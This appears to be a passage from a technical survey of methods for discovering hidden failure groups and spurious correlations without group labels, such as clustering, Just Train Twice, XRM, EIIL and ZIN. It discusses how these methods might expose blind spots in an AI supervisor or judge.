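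Medical images show the same problem. *Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) clustered retinal photographs, skin lesions and chest X-rays, and compared the clusters with the recorded attribute most closely tied to the model's failures. It measured purity, which is high when each cluster is mostly one group. Clusters based on the images alone scored between 0.21 and 0.31, while groups based on the real records scored at least 0.95. ExMap scored 0.61 on the X-rays but only 0.08 and 0.23 on the other two. The paper's own method scored between 0.55 and 0.81, but it requires a list of attributes and some cases labelled with them, so it cannot find an attribute that nobody has listed.

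Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, give a reason to expect such gaps. Training teaches a network to ignore variations that seem irrelevant to its task, and some of these variations cause its failures. They therefore clustered X-rays by their mix of coarse and fine detail, without using the network's embeddings. The network's performance varied more between these clusters than between random groups of the same sizes, in some tests nearly twice as much.

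A search for an AI judge's blind spots would probably need text embeddings, but these tend to reflect wording more than substance. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics (2026)* examined a model tuned to match people with statements they would prefer, and found that surface similarity between texts caused 61% of 913 errors. In *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge (2025)*, standard clustering of written error reports agreed poorly with a human annotator's groupings, while a language model that built up the groups step by step agreed much better.

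### Small groups and the number of clusters

Small groups easily disappear into large clusters. Sohoni and colleagues first tried ordinary clustering algorithms, which often missed small clumps, even well-separated ones. In the running example, a single cluster of all the answers that cite a source would look only mildly weak, just as the group described by the overly broad name "answers with citations" did.

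Using more clusters helps only up to a point. On U-MNIST, worst-group accuracy was 95.0% with 2 clusters per class, 96.3% with 5, 94.4% with 25 and 90.8% with 100, which is lower than with standard training. Very small clusters can also look bad by chance. If a supervisor made errors at random on 5% of 10,000 answers, and the answers were split into 100 equal clusters, the worst cluster would typically have an error rate of about 11%.

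Better features can reduce the problem, but they may require knowing the groups. *ℓBISG (2026)* clusters surnames to predict race and ethnicity. With 500 clusters of raw embeddings, average precision for Florida's small Asian group was 0.15. Scoring each surname against lists of names typical of each group before clustering raised it to 0.25. The choice of clustering algorithm can matter too. *AIA² (2026)* uses clusters to decide where to add training data. In its tests, the common k-means algorithm did about as well as the default on text classification but clearly worse on finding names in text.

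### Clusters are candidates, not errors

Many differences between clusters are harmless. On ISIC, GEORGE often separated the images with patches by patch colour, which is not a fault in the model. Someone has to compare the model's answers with correct ones to learn which clusters it handles badly.

*Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) kept these two stages apart. It used a version of Domino, a method by Eyuboglu and colleagues that normally uses errors to form its clusters, but withheld the correct diagnoses. The clusters came from a general image embedding and the tested model's predictions. Accuracy was below 60% in some clusters of chest X-rays and around 90% in most, while no group based on recorded attributes such as age and sex had accuracy that low. In one cluster of 738 skin lesions, accuracy was 5%. But calculating these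 figures required the diagnoses. The X-ray clusters also matched the recorded attributes poorly, so the records did not explain what the cases in a failing cluster had in common.

A network does not necessarily do worse on an unusual cluster, either. Halimi and colleagues pooled the X-rays that fitted none of their main clusters. The network usually did worse on these X-rays, but it did better on them for two conditions in a Spanish collection.

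### Clustering a supervisor's judgements

Clustering can suggest kinds of case for a supervisor without a reference signal. *RewardExplainer (2026)* generated explanations of a reward model's preferences on 100 pairs of responses and clustered the explanations. The clusters included preferences for concrete examples, a closing summary and an explicit statement of confidence. The clusters alone cannot show which of these preferences are errors.

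A reference signal can show whether the supervisor's judgments in a cluster are wrong. In *SLMJury (2026)*, AI judges occasionally rejected correct solutions to competition mathematics problems that used uncommon notation. Clustering might have identified "uncommon notation" as a kind of case, but a symbolic algebra program was needed to confirm that the rejected answers were right.

Sohoni and colleagues argue that a badly handled group must be separate in the embedding, because if a model gets some cases with the same correct label right and others wrong, its outputs differ and so must its embeddings. This argument is also much weaker for a supervisor. Without trusted labels, a researcher can group cases only by the supervisor's own judgements, and cases with the same judgement need not have different embeddings. For example, an AI judge that ignores citations may mark two answers correct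 when one cites a real source and the other an invented one, and it may give them nearly identical embeddings. A different model's embedding might separate them, but only if that model detects whether a source exists.

GEORGE's retraining step could even make matters worse, because group DRO reduces a cluster's loss against whatever labels it receives. If the worst cluster consisted of invented sources that the supervisor had marked correct, group DRO would train the new model to approve invented sources more reliably. Someone would have to correct those labels before retraining.

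Sohoni and colleagues tested GEORGE on data with random label errors. It still beat standard training by 3 points on U-MNIST, as long as they discarded small clusters and each class had fewer wrong labels than its smallest hidden group had members. But discarding small clusters could also remove a small blind spot.

They also suggest, without testing it, that a small set of trusted labels could expose a cluster of mislabelled cases. Suppose any answer that cites an invented source is incorrect, and the answers of this kind that the supervisor approved form a cluster containing 2% of all its approved answers. An expert then supplies 300 answers known to be correct. About six of them would fall in an ordinary cluster of that size, with only about a 0.2% chance that none would, but almost none should fall in the cluster of answers with invented sources. Without trusted labels, an expert could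 inspect a few answers from each cluster, which takes far less time than rechecking every answer.

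## Using a first model's mistakes to mark hidden groups

On Waterbirds, GEORGE's clusters mostly picked out the cases its first model got wrong or nearly got wrong. A simpler family of methods skips the clustering and treats a first model's mistakes on its own training data as a rough sample of the hidden group.

### Why early mistakes mark the exceptions

Neural networks learn some patterns sooner than others. In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) tested this with coloured pictures of handwritten digits, 99% of which had their digit's usual colour. A network trained to recognise the digits correctly classified only 50.3% of test pictures in which colour and digit were unrelated, compared with 96.4% after training on pictures without the correlation. When the task was to recognise the colours instead, the correlation did almost no harm: accuracy was 99.97% with it and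 100% without it. Nam and colleagues conclude that a spurious correlation misleads a network only if it is easier to learn than the intended task.

They also found that, during training, the loss quickly fell almost to zero on pictures that fitted the harmful correlation. On the exceptions, it rose at first and began to fall only when the loss on the other pictures had nearly vanished. Between these two drops, the network gets most typical pictures right and many exceptions wrong, so its mistakes are a good place to look for exceptions.

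A large network can later memorise the exceptions too, which leaves no mistakes to collect, as Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen (2022) point out in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*. The training data must also contain some exceptions. In *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023) tested existing methods on photographs of a robotic arm holding coloured objects, leaving some combinations of shape and colour out of the training data. Most of the methods did no better than standard training.

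### Just Train Twice

The best-known method of this kind is Just Train Twice (JTT), by Liu and colleagues. It has four steps:

1. Train a model in the standard way, but only for T steps.
2. Collect the *flagged set* E, which contains every training case that this model misclassifies.
3. Make a new training set with λ copies of each case in E and one copy of every other case.
4. Train a new model on this set in the standard way.

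The second model therefore minimises

λ × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) over the cases in E + Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) over all other cases

where ℓ is the loss, as before. Liu and colleagues chose T and λ with the help of a smaller set of cases that had group labels, without which the gains disappear. For Waterbirds they settled on 60 passes through the data and 100 copies, for CelebA on one pass and 50 copies, and for the two text datasets on two passes and 6 copies.

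The table gives worst-group accuracy. Group DRO had the real group labels for training, so its accuracy is a rough upper bound. The last column is JTT's gain over standard training divided by group DRO's gain.

| Dataset | Standard training | JTT | Group DRO | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 86.7% | 91.4% | 14.1 / 18.8 = 75% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% | 33.9 / 41.7 = 81% |
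| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 72.6% | 77.7% | 4.7 / 9.8 = 48% |
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 69.3% | 69.9% | 11.9 / 12.5 = 95% |

The paper's headline figure is the mean share, 75%, but the shares vary widely, and the highest, for CivilComments, is the least impressive. Group DRO can't handle that dataset's 16 overlapping groups, so it trained on four coarser ones, and Liu and colleagues note that simply balancing toxic and non-toxic comments works about as well. JTT also lowered average accuracy on every dataset, by 1.5 points (CivilComments) to 7.6 points (CelebA).

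Other researchers have roughly reproduced the image results, though newer methods have overtaken JTT. In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) list JTT at 83.8% on Waterbirds and 81.5% on CelebA. Their Waterbirds figure for standard training is ten points lower than Liu and colleagues' figure, but JTT still closes about 76% of the gap. Their own method, POTER, scores 90.9% and 90.4%, using group labels only for the same smaller set. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) reports that JTT's worst-group accuracy is only 60.4% on chest X-rays from the CheXpert collection, with an average of 75.2%.

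### What the flagged set contains

JTT is a much poorer locator than these scores suggest. The 87.5% recall and 19.1% precision mentioned earlier for Waterbirds mean that the flagged set held about 256 images, including 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land, the group on which standard training did worst. Liu and colleagues also report how over-represented each group was among the flagged images. Combined with the size of each group, this gives approximate counts:

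| Group | Training images | Flagged | Share of original training set | Share of second training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 4 | 73% | 13% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 135 | 22% | 48% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 68 | 4% | 23% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 49 | 1% | 16% |

More than half of the flagged images show waterbirds on water, where the correlation holds and a model with standard training is 96.3% accurate. Liu and colleagues suspect that the first model misclassifies these because waterbirds are rare in the data. Someone looking through the 256 images without knowing the groups might well conclude that the model has trouble with waterbirds in general.

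The last two columns show why the method still works. In the original data, 98% of the birds pictured over land are landbirds, so a model can label almost all of them correctly from the background alone. In the second training set, only 44% are, so the background loses most of its predictive value and the second model has to use the bird itself.

Which images the first model flags hardly matters for this purpose, as long as the mix of groups is right. When Liu and colleagues replaced every flagged image with a random one from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell only from 86.7% to 86.0%. It fell to 80.7% when they instead removed the waterbirds on water from the flagged set, so these images help the repair even though they make the set hard to interpret.

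Results were similar on the other datasets. On CelebA, the flagged set included 94.7% of the blond men, but only 9.4% of the flagged portraits showed blond men, while about three-quarters showed blond women. On MultiNLI, the first model misclassified roughly 30% of the training data. The worst group made up 2.2% of these mistakes, barely twice its share of the data, and JTT also closed the least of the gap on this dataset.

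On CivilComments, the first model seems to have labelled almost every comment non-toxic. The flagged set contained about 95% of the toxic comments that mentioned any given identity, and at most about 1% of the non-toxic ones. It therefore largely reproduced the toxicity label, which explains why balancing the labels works just as well. None of the four datasets shows JTT isolating a group that a reader could then name.

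### Choosing the hard cases during training

JTT fixes its flagged set once. Two older methods keep revising which cases count as hard.

*Learning from Failure* (LfF), the method that Nam and colleagues built on their findings, trains two networks side by side. The first is meant to rely on the easy correlation. Its loss is (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the probability it gives to the labelled answer and q is a setting between 0 and 1. Compared with the usual loss, −log p, this multiplies each case's influence on training by p^q, so cases that the network already gets right count for more and its early habits harden. The second network uses the usual loss, with each case weighted by

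W = (first network's loss) / (first network's loss + second network's loss)

Suppose the first network gives the labelled answer a probability of 5% and the second gives it 50%. The losses are 3.0 and 0.69, so the weight is 0.81. For an easy case, with probabilities of 99% and 80%, the weight is 0.04.

CVaR DRO is named after *conditional value at risk*, a measure from finance. It needs only one model, and minimises the average loss over whichever fraction α of the training cases currently has the highest loss:

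(1/(αn)) × (sum of the αn largest losses)

CVaR DRO minimizes the average loss over the fraction α of cases with the highest loss. No group that contains at least a fraction α of the cases can have a higher average loss than this, so lowering it also limits the loss of the worst such group, even if nobody has identified that group. Despite this guarantee, the results were weak. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, CVaR DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 75.9% on Waterbirds and 64.4% on CelebA, and LfF reached 78.0% and 77.2%. On the two text datasets, neither method gained more than about three points over standard training.

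CVaR DRO seems to struggle because the examples it targets keep changing. On Waterbirds, waterbirds on land made up between 1% and 10% of the highest-loss fraction during training, and at some points that fraction contained only 20% of the group. Liu and colleagues then made JTT's flagged set change too, by recomputing it during the second round of training. Recomputing it every 50 passes gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.6%, slightly better than never recomputing it, but every 20 passes gave 72.1%, no better than standard training. They say they don't know why a fixed set works so much better.

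### When a correct prediction counts as a mistake

All of these methods count a prediction as a mistake when it disagrees with the label. If the label is wrong and the first model is right, the case goes into the flagged set, and the second model is trained on the wrong label λ times.

A rough calculation shows how little it takes. Suppose a share ε of the labels is wrong and the first model predicts every case correctly. It then disagrees with exactly the wrong labels. In the second training set they outnumber the right ones as soon as λε is greater than 1 − ε, that is, when

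ε > 1 / (1 + λ)

The threshold is about 1% with 100 copies, the setting for Waterbirds, 2% with 50 copies, and 14% with 6 copies. Real first models also make other mistakes, which raises the threshold somewhat.

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty*, flipped labels at random and measured the damage. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy changed as follows:

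| Labels flipped | Standard training | JTT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.7% | 84.6% |
| 10% | 64.8% | 56.5% |
| 20% | 64.9% | 6.0% |
| 30% | 62.9% | 2.7% |

With 30% of the labels flipped, JTT's average accuracy was 10.7%. Random guessing would give 50%, so the second model had learned to usually give the wrong answer, as one would expect if nearly all the repeated labels were wrong. LfF still performed well on Waterbirds, but on CelebA its worst-group accuracy fell from 78.8% to 8.0% with only 10% of the labels flipped.

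The collapse is partly due to the settings. With λ = 1, JTT is just standard training, so anyone with a trusted set of cases to tune on could have reduced λ and avoided the worst of the collapse. Ahn and Yun (2022), in *Denoising after Entropy-based Debiasing*, tuned JTT on data that also contained wrong labels. With 10% of the labels replaced at random, JTT beat standard training by 24 points on coloured digits but stayed within two points of it, above or below, on three sets of photographs.

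Cleaning the labels first doesn't solve the problem, because the usual cleaning methods also treat a high loss as a sign of a wrong label. When Ahn and Yun ran several of these methods on data with almost 5,000 wrong labels, they removed nearly all the wrong labels but also discarded valuable exceptions.

The first model's uncertainty is a better signal than its mistakes, because it doesn't depend on the label. If a picture of a landbird on land is labelled "waterbird", the first model will confidently answer "landbird", so the loss is high but the uncertainty is low. The model is more likely to be unsure about a waterbird on land. When Oh and colleagues repeated the uncertain cases instead of the misclassified ones, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 82.8% with clean labels and 81.8% with 30% of them flipped. The same distinction could help in checking a supervisor, since cases where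 a model confidently contradicts the supervisor's label are natural ones to send to an expert.

### When the wrong labels share a region

Randomly flipping labels is a poor way to simulate a blind spot. JTT's effect on a blind spot depends on how the first model classifies the cases in it.

Suppose the training labels are grades from the supervisor that misgrades 120 of 200 answers with invented sources. If the first model somehow grades all 200 correctly, its grades differ from the 120 wrong labels, so JTT flags those examples. With 100 copies of each, the second model trains on 12,000 wrong grades for such answers and 80 right ones, and learns to misgrade them more consistently than the supervisor did.

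But suppose the first model ignores sources, as the supervisor usually does, and approves all 200 answers. It then disagrees with the supervisor only on the 80 answers that the supervisor correctly rejected. JTT repeats those, so the second model trains on 8,000 correct grades and 120 wrong ones. Here JTT would help to repair the blind spot, although the flagged set would contain none of the supervisor's errors. If the supervisor had also approved all 200 answers, JTT would have flagged none of them, and the second model would have the same blind spot. The grades alone aren't enough to tell these cases apart, for the same reason that they aren't enough to distinguish the two worlds described earlier.

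Jo and colleagues ran the closest available experiment. They flipped labels only in the groups that break the correlation, and compared POTER with KNN-RAD, an earlier method designed to cope with wrong labels. KNN-RAD corrects each label by looking at similar cases, then retrains the model's last layer. On Waterbirds, these groups contain 240 training images, so flipping 60% of their labels changes about 144, or 3% of the training set. KNN-RAD's worst-group accuracy fell from 88.1% with 10% of these labels flipped to 7.5% with 60% flipped. On CelebA, flipping 60% of the blond men's labels changes only about 830 of 162,770 labels, but KNN-RAD's worst-group accuracy still fell from 79.4% to 63.7%. Looking at similar cases doesn't help when most of them have the same wrong label. Jo and colleagues did not include JTT in this test.

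POTER still reached 78.3% and 84.8% with 60% of the labels flipped. It ignores the loss and weights each training case by how closely its embedding matches trusted cases with the same label. A picture of a landbird on land mislabelled "waterbird" gets little weight because it doesn't resemble the trusted pictures of waterbirds on land. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) also uses a trusted set to weight training cases. Its worst-group accuracy dropped only slightly when up to 40% of the labels on the cases being weighted were wrong, and nearly all the mislabelled minority cases ended up with weights close to zero. Both methods need trusted cases from the groups at risk, so somebody must already have identified those groups.

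### Keeping the easy cases instead

Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied labels from an actual flawed supervisor. They trained a weak image model on a small labelled set, let it label a larger one, and trained a stronger student on those labels. In some experiments the weak model's training data contained a spurious correlation. The student's advantage over the weak model shrank as the share of exceptions to that correlation rose, plausibly because the weak model labelled those cases worst.

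Their remedy is nearly the reverse of JTT. They train the student once, keep only its most confident cases, and train it again on those. They also use the loss that LfF uses to strengthen a network's biases, but here they use it to reduce the influence of labels to which the student assigns low probability. Compared with ordinary training on the weak model's labels, the method raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 21% on Waterbirds, 4% on a set of faces and 8% on pictures of cats and dogs (relative gains, not percentage points). Average accuracy improved in 67 of 70 comparisons.

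Choosing whether to repeat hard cases in training or drop them requires knowing whether the supervisor labelled them correctly, because only correctly labelled cases are worth repeating. Dropping hard cases doesn't remove errors that the student has already copied with confidence, since those cases don't look hard and so stay in the training set.

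## Choosing settings when no groups are labelled

Every method described so far has settings that must be chosen, such as how long to train JTT's first model and how many copies of each flagged case to add. Researchers usually train many versions with different settings, score each on a *validation set* (cases kept out of training), and keep the best. Liu and colleagues scored their versions of JTT by worst-group accuracy, so JTT needs some group labels even though it trains without them.

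### Tuning for average accuracy

Liu and colleagues also chose settings by average validation accuracy, which needs no group labels. Worst-group accuracy on the test set fell sharply for all three methods they tried:

| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | Waterbirds, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% |
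| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 44.1% | 77.2% | 24.4% |
| CVaR DRO | 75.9% | 62.0% | 64.4% | 36.1% |

When tuned for the average, all three methods did worse than standard training tuned for the worst group (72.6% and 47.2%). Tuning for the average tended to favour longer training and weaker penalties on large weights, which both make it easier for a network to memorise the exceptions. JTT is also sensitive to the length of its first round. On Waterbirds it worked well only when the first model trained for about 40 to 60 passes through the data.

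Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison more thoroughly in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method on each of the four datasets and ran every combination five times. The table shows worst-group accuracy averaged over the datasets. Class balancing gives rare labels more weight in training.

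| Method | Group labels in training? | Tuned for worst group | Tuned for average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | No | 73.5% | 57.9% |
| JTT | No | 74.1% | 54.4% |
| Class balancing | No | 76.2% | 63.1% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 80.5% | 65.6% |

On these datasets, group labels matter more for choosing a model than for training it. Standard training with group labels only in the validation set scored 73.5%, while group DRO with group labels for the whole training set but none for tuning scored 65.6%.

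The results also weaken the case for JTT. With the same careful tuning, standard training scored 85.5% on Waterbirds and 79.7% on CelebA, compared with 85.6% and 75.6% for JTT. Some of JTT's original advantage may have come from comparing it with a poorly tuned baseline.

### How many labelled cases tuning needs

Tuning requires few group labels. When Liu and colleagues cut the Waterbirds validation set to a tenth of its size, or 119 images, JTT still reached 86.9%. When they halved it again, to about 60 images, JTT fell to 76.0%. On CelebA, tuning with 993 portraits worked as well as tuning with the full 19,867.

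Some luck may be involved. If blond men are as common among those 993 portraits as in the training data, there are only eight or nine of them, and a single mistake changes the measured accuracy for that group by more than 11 points. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports this problem in a version of CelebA with very few minority cases for validation, where the setting that scored best in validation generalised worse than one the researchers had rejected.

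The main difficulty with an unknown blind spot is knowing what to label, not the effort of labelling. Someone has to suspect that backgrounds matter before they can label 119 birds by background.

Someone who knows the groups has better options than JTT. One is DFR, which retrains only the last layer of a network on a small set of group-labelled cases. It scores 92.9% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA in the comparison in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026). In *Discovering Environments with XRM*, Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023) argue that needing a group-labelled validation set defeats the purpose of discovering groups automatically.

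### Using the classes instead

Every classification dataset has class labels, such as "waterbird" and "landbird", and these can partly replace group labels. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, trained more than 10,000 models using 20 methods on 12 datasets. They found it surprisingly effective to choose models by *worst-class accuracy*, a model's accuracy on its worst class. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* uses the same rule for comparisons without group labels.

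Class labels can also guide training. The class balancing in the table above samples rare classes more often, so that each training batch has, on average, the same number of cases from each class. It adds no settings to those of standard training, while JTT adds two. Without group labels for tuning, it beat JTT by almost nine points. Idrissi and colleagues also tried discarding cases from the larger classes until all were the same size, but this did worse than standard training, perhaps because it can discard the few cases from the worst group.

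Class balancing helps only if the hidden group belongs to a rare class. Blond people appear in 15% of CelebA's training portraits, and 11% of the comments in CivilComments are toxic. MultiNLI's three classes are already equal in size, and balancing them made almost no difference (68.0% against 67.6%).

Worst-class accuracy has a similar limit. Suppose that 2,000 of the 10,000 answers in the running example are incorrect, including all 200 with invented sources. If a model approves 120 of those 200, its average accuracy falls by only 1.2 points, but its accuracy on incorrect answers falls by 6. If 120 errors were instead spread across both classes in proportion to their size, worst-class accuracy would also fall by only 1.2 points.

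### Using a simple model's predictions as groups

Tsirigotis and colleagues replace the missing group labels with the predictions of a deliberately simple classifier. Their method, uLA, has four steps:

1. Train a network on the images without any labels, by teaching it to recognise altered versions of the same picture. (For Waterbirds, they used a network that others had already trained on a large image collection.)
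2. Freeze this network and train a linear classifier on its embeddings to predict the class. Such a classifier can't memorise many exceptions, so it should rely on the easy correlation.
3. Train the main model with a handicap. During training, add to its score for each label the logarithm of that label's share among the cases to which the simple classifier gave the same answer. Remove the handicap afterwards.
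4. Divide the validation cases by true label and by the simple classifier's prediction. Choose the settings with the best average or worst accuracy across these cells.

Suppose the simple classifier relies entirely on the background in Waterbirds. Of the training images with land backgrounds, 98.4% show landbirds, so the handicap favours "landbird" by about 4.1 points on the logarithmic scale. To label a waterbird on land correctly, the main model has to overcome that handicap using the bird itself. It gains little by learning the background, because the handicap already supplies that information.

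With no group labels at any stage, uLA reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.1% on Waterbirds and 86.5% on CelebA. In a test on small, artificially corrupted photographs, its validation score correlated with real accuracy averaged over the groups at 0.82. The correlation was 0.69 when the researchers trained the network in step 1 with class labels, which can let it memorise the exceptions.

XRM, the method of Pezeshki and colleagues, instead makes two models increasingly biased:

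1. Split the training data at random into halves and train one of two "twin" networks on each.
2. During training, let each twin predict the cases that only the other twin trains on. If a prediction differs from the label, sometimes replace the label with the prediction. With K classes and a predicted probability p, the chance of replacement is (p − 1/K) × K/(K − 1). With two classes, that is 80% for a prediction made with 90% confidence and zero for one made with 50%.
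3. Choose the settings that leave the most labels changed at the end.
4. Go back to the original labels and mark every case that either twin gets wrong. Each combination of label and mark becomes a group.
5. Train a new model on these groups, for example with group DRO, and use the same groups to choose its settings.

As with JTT, the mistakes are likely to be exceptions to an easy correlation. Replacing their labels removes the evidence against the correlation, so the twins come to rely on it more. Pezeshki and colleagues compared worst-group accuracy with no group labels in training or validation, except in the last row:

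| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 66.4% | 54.3% | 67.9% | 67.2% |
| Learning from Failure | 75.0% | 53.0% | 57.3% | 42.2% |
| JTT | 71.2% | 48.3% | 65.1% | 51.0% |
| Group DRO with XRM's groups | 88.1% | 89.1% | 72.1% | 72.2% |
| Group DRO with real group labels | 86.5% | 88.3% | 73.4% | 73.8% |

On average, XRM's groups worked as well as the real ones, while JTT and Learning from Failure did worse than standard training. XRM also located the exceptions more precisely than JTT. On Waterbirds, it changed labels almost only in the two smallest groups, while more than half of the images JTT flagged showed waterbirds on water.

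There is some evidence that XRM can reveal a correlation nobody had labelled. Pezeshki and colleagues ran it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with no group labels. The planes it left unmarked were mostly in blue skies and the unmarked deer were mostly in green landscapes, while the planes and deer it marked had less typical backgrounds. People still had to look at the pictures to recognise the pattern.

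Results from 2026 are mixed. Jo and colleagues tested a version of POTER that uses no group labels and chooses settings by average validation accuracy. It reached 89.3% on Waterbirds, compared with 90.9% for the normal version. They expect this to work when the validation data resemble the test data. But the Waterbirds test data contain far more exceptions than the training data, so a validation set that resembles them already reflects someone's knowledge that backgrounds matter. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* describes a method that needs neither group labels nor retraining. Its gains are smaller, from 45.9% to 63.8% on Waterbirds and from 43.4% to 53.8% on CelebA. By comparison, a method that trains on group labels reaches just over 91% on both datasets (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025, *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*).

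### Splitting the data where a model's fit differs most

*Invariant learning* is the search for features whose link with the label stays the same across parts of the data, called *environments*. Chest X-rays from two hospitals could form two environments. A hospital's logo may predict disease in one and not in the other, while the signs of disease in the lung should mean the same in both. The usual methods require someone to say which environment each case belongs to.

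Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, infer the environments from the data. Their method, EIIL, works as follows:

1. Train a reference model in the standard way and freeze it.
2. Give each training case a probability of belonging to each of two environments. Adjust these probabilities until the reference model fits the environments as badly as possible.
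3. Train a new model that works well in both environments, using group DRO or an invariant learning method such as *invariant risk minimisation* (IRM).

In step 2, EIIL measures bad fit by how quickly the loss in an environment would change if all the reference model's outputs were scaled slightly up or down by the same factor. Suppose the reference model relies only on colour. Larger outputs would reduce the loss where colour always matches the label, and smaller outputs would reduce it where colour never matches. Creager and colleagues prove that for such a model, the split that maximises this measure puts all the matches in one environment and all the mismatches in the other. Colour then predicts opposite labels in the two environments, so a model that must work in both has to use something else.

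On coloured digits, where colour predicted the label in training but usually pointed to the wrong label in the test, standard training was 13.8% accurate. IRM reached 65.5% with environments defined by researchers and 68.4% with environments from EIIL. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so even a model that identified every digit by its shape would have scored only 75%. EIIL raised worst-group accuracy from 60.3% to 78.7% on Waterbirds and from 61.6% to 67.0% on CivilComments, but on CivilComments the researchers used worst-group validation accuracy to choose the settings. Pezeshki and colleagues list EIIL without any group labels at 64.5% on Waterbirds and 41.7% on CelebA, both lower than their figures for standard training.

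EIIL depends heavily on the reference model learning the misleading feature. When Creager and colleagues mislabelled fewer than 10% of the digits, shape predicted the label better than colour did. The reference model learned shape, the correct feature, so EIIL split the data by shape and the final model did badly.

A second difficulty arises when the data contain more than one spurious correlation. In *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2022) analyse a case with two misleading features, one more strongly linked to the label than the other. EIIL's split exposes the stronger feature. The weaker one predicts the label equally well in both parts, so it looks reliable and the final model uses it. A supervisor with several blind spots could cause the same problem, since the most obvious one might hide the rest.

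### Why the data cannot show which feature to trust

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove that no method can solve this problem in general from inputs and labels alone. Take digits that have a shape and a colour, each of which may or may not match the label:

| Shape matches the label? | Colour matches the label? | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 63.75% |
| Yes | No | 11.25% |
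| No | Yes | 21.25% |
| No | No | 3.75% |

Overall, shape matches the label 75% of the time and colour 85%. Two different histories could have produced these figures:

- *Shape is stable.* It matches the label 75% of the time everywhere. Colour matches 80% of the time in one half of the data and 90% in the other.
- *Colour is stable.* It matches the label 85% of the time everywhere. Shape matches 80% of the time in one half and 70% in the other.

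Once the two halves are mixed, both histories give the same four shares. A method that learns to trust shape is right under the first history and wrong under the second. This resembles the earlier argument about two worlds with the same judgements, but here the doubt is about which feature to trust. Lin and colleagues prove that for any data of this kind, some other division into stable and spurious features fits equally well.

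They built both versions and tested several methods on new data in which the unstable feature matched the label only 10% of the time:

| Method | Accuracy when shape is stable | Accuracy when colour is stable |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from Failure | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM, given the two halves | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Only IRM, which was given the half each case came from, did well on both. XRM has the same weakness as the other methods. In a similar test, Pezeshki and colleagues found that XRM raised accuracy from 37% to 71% when shape was stable but lowered it from 85% to 57% when colour was stable.

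The good results without group labels therefore depend on an assumption, usually that the network should ignore the feature it learns most easily. This is true of backgrounds in Waterbirds and gender in CelebA, but nobody can check it for an unknown blind spot from the same inputs and labels.

### Extra information that can settle the question

Lin and colleagues show that extra information about each case, Z, can make the problem solvable. Z might be the time or place a photograph was taken. Their method, ZIN, learns to divide the cases into environments using only Z. It looks for the division in which a separate predictor for each environment would improve most on a single shared predictor. At the same time, it trains the shared predictor to use features for which separate predictors would improve little on it, however the cases are divided.

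Z must meet two conditions. H(Y | X) is the uncertainty left about the label Y once X is known, and ρ(Z) is a division of the cases based on Z.

1. *Z must leave the stable features stable.* Once these features are known, no division based on Z may give further information about the label: H(Y | stable features, ρ(Z)) = H(Y | stable features).
2. *Z must expose every spurious feature.* For each one, there must be some division based on Z that changes its link with the label: H(Y | spurious feature) − H(Y | spurious feature, ρ(Z)) must be greater than zero by some fixed amount.

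Lin and colleagues prove, under some further technical assumptions, that these conditions are sufficient and that the method fails if either is broken. The first condition rules out anything that directly causes the label or results from it. It also rules out assigning each case to an environment individually based on its input and label, as EIIL does.

In one experiment, models had to tell whether a celebrity was smiling, and the training data linked smiling to gender. ZIN received other attributes as Z, such as youth, glasses and a big nose, but not gender. Accuracy in the worst test environment was 47.6% with standard training. ZIN had the same accuracy with one attribute, but reached 63.5% with four and 67.3% with seven. IRM with environments based on gender reached 75.0%. In another experiment, models learned to identify types of land cover from satellite data on places outside Africa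 and were tested on Africa. Accuracy was 58.3% with standard training, 66.1% when Z was location, and 62.5% when Z was climate. Climate probably did worse because it helps to predict land cover directly, which breaks the first condition.

### Settings chosen by the supervisor's own grades

Both conditions are hard to meet when the labels are a supervisor's grades. If some raters are stricter than others, using the rater's identity as Z breaks the first condition, because identity affects the grade directly. The topic of a question or the model that wrote the answer might be safer. But if the supervisor overlooks invented sources equally often on every topic and for every model, the blind spot would look like a stable rule, because the link between citing a source and getting a good grade is the same in every division. This breaks the second condition.

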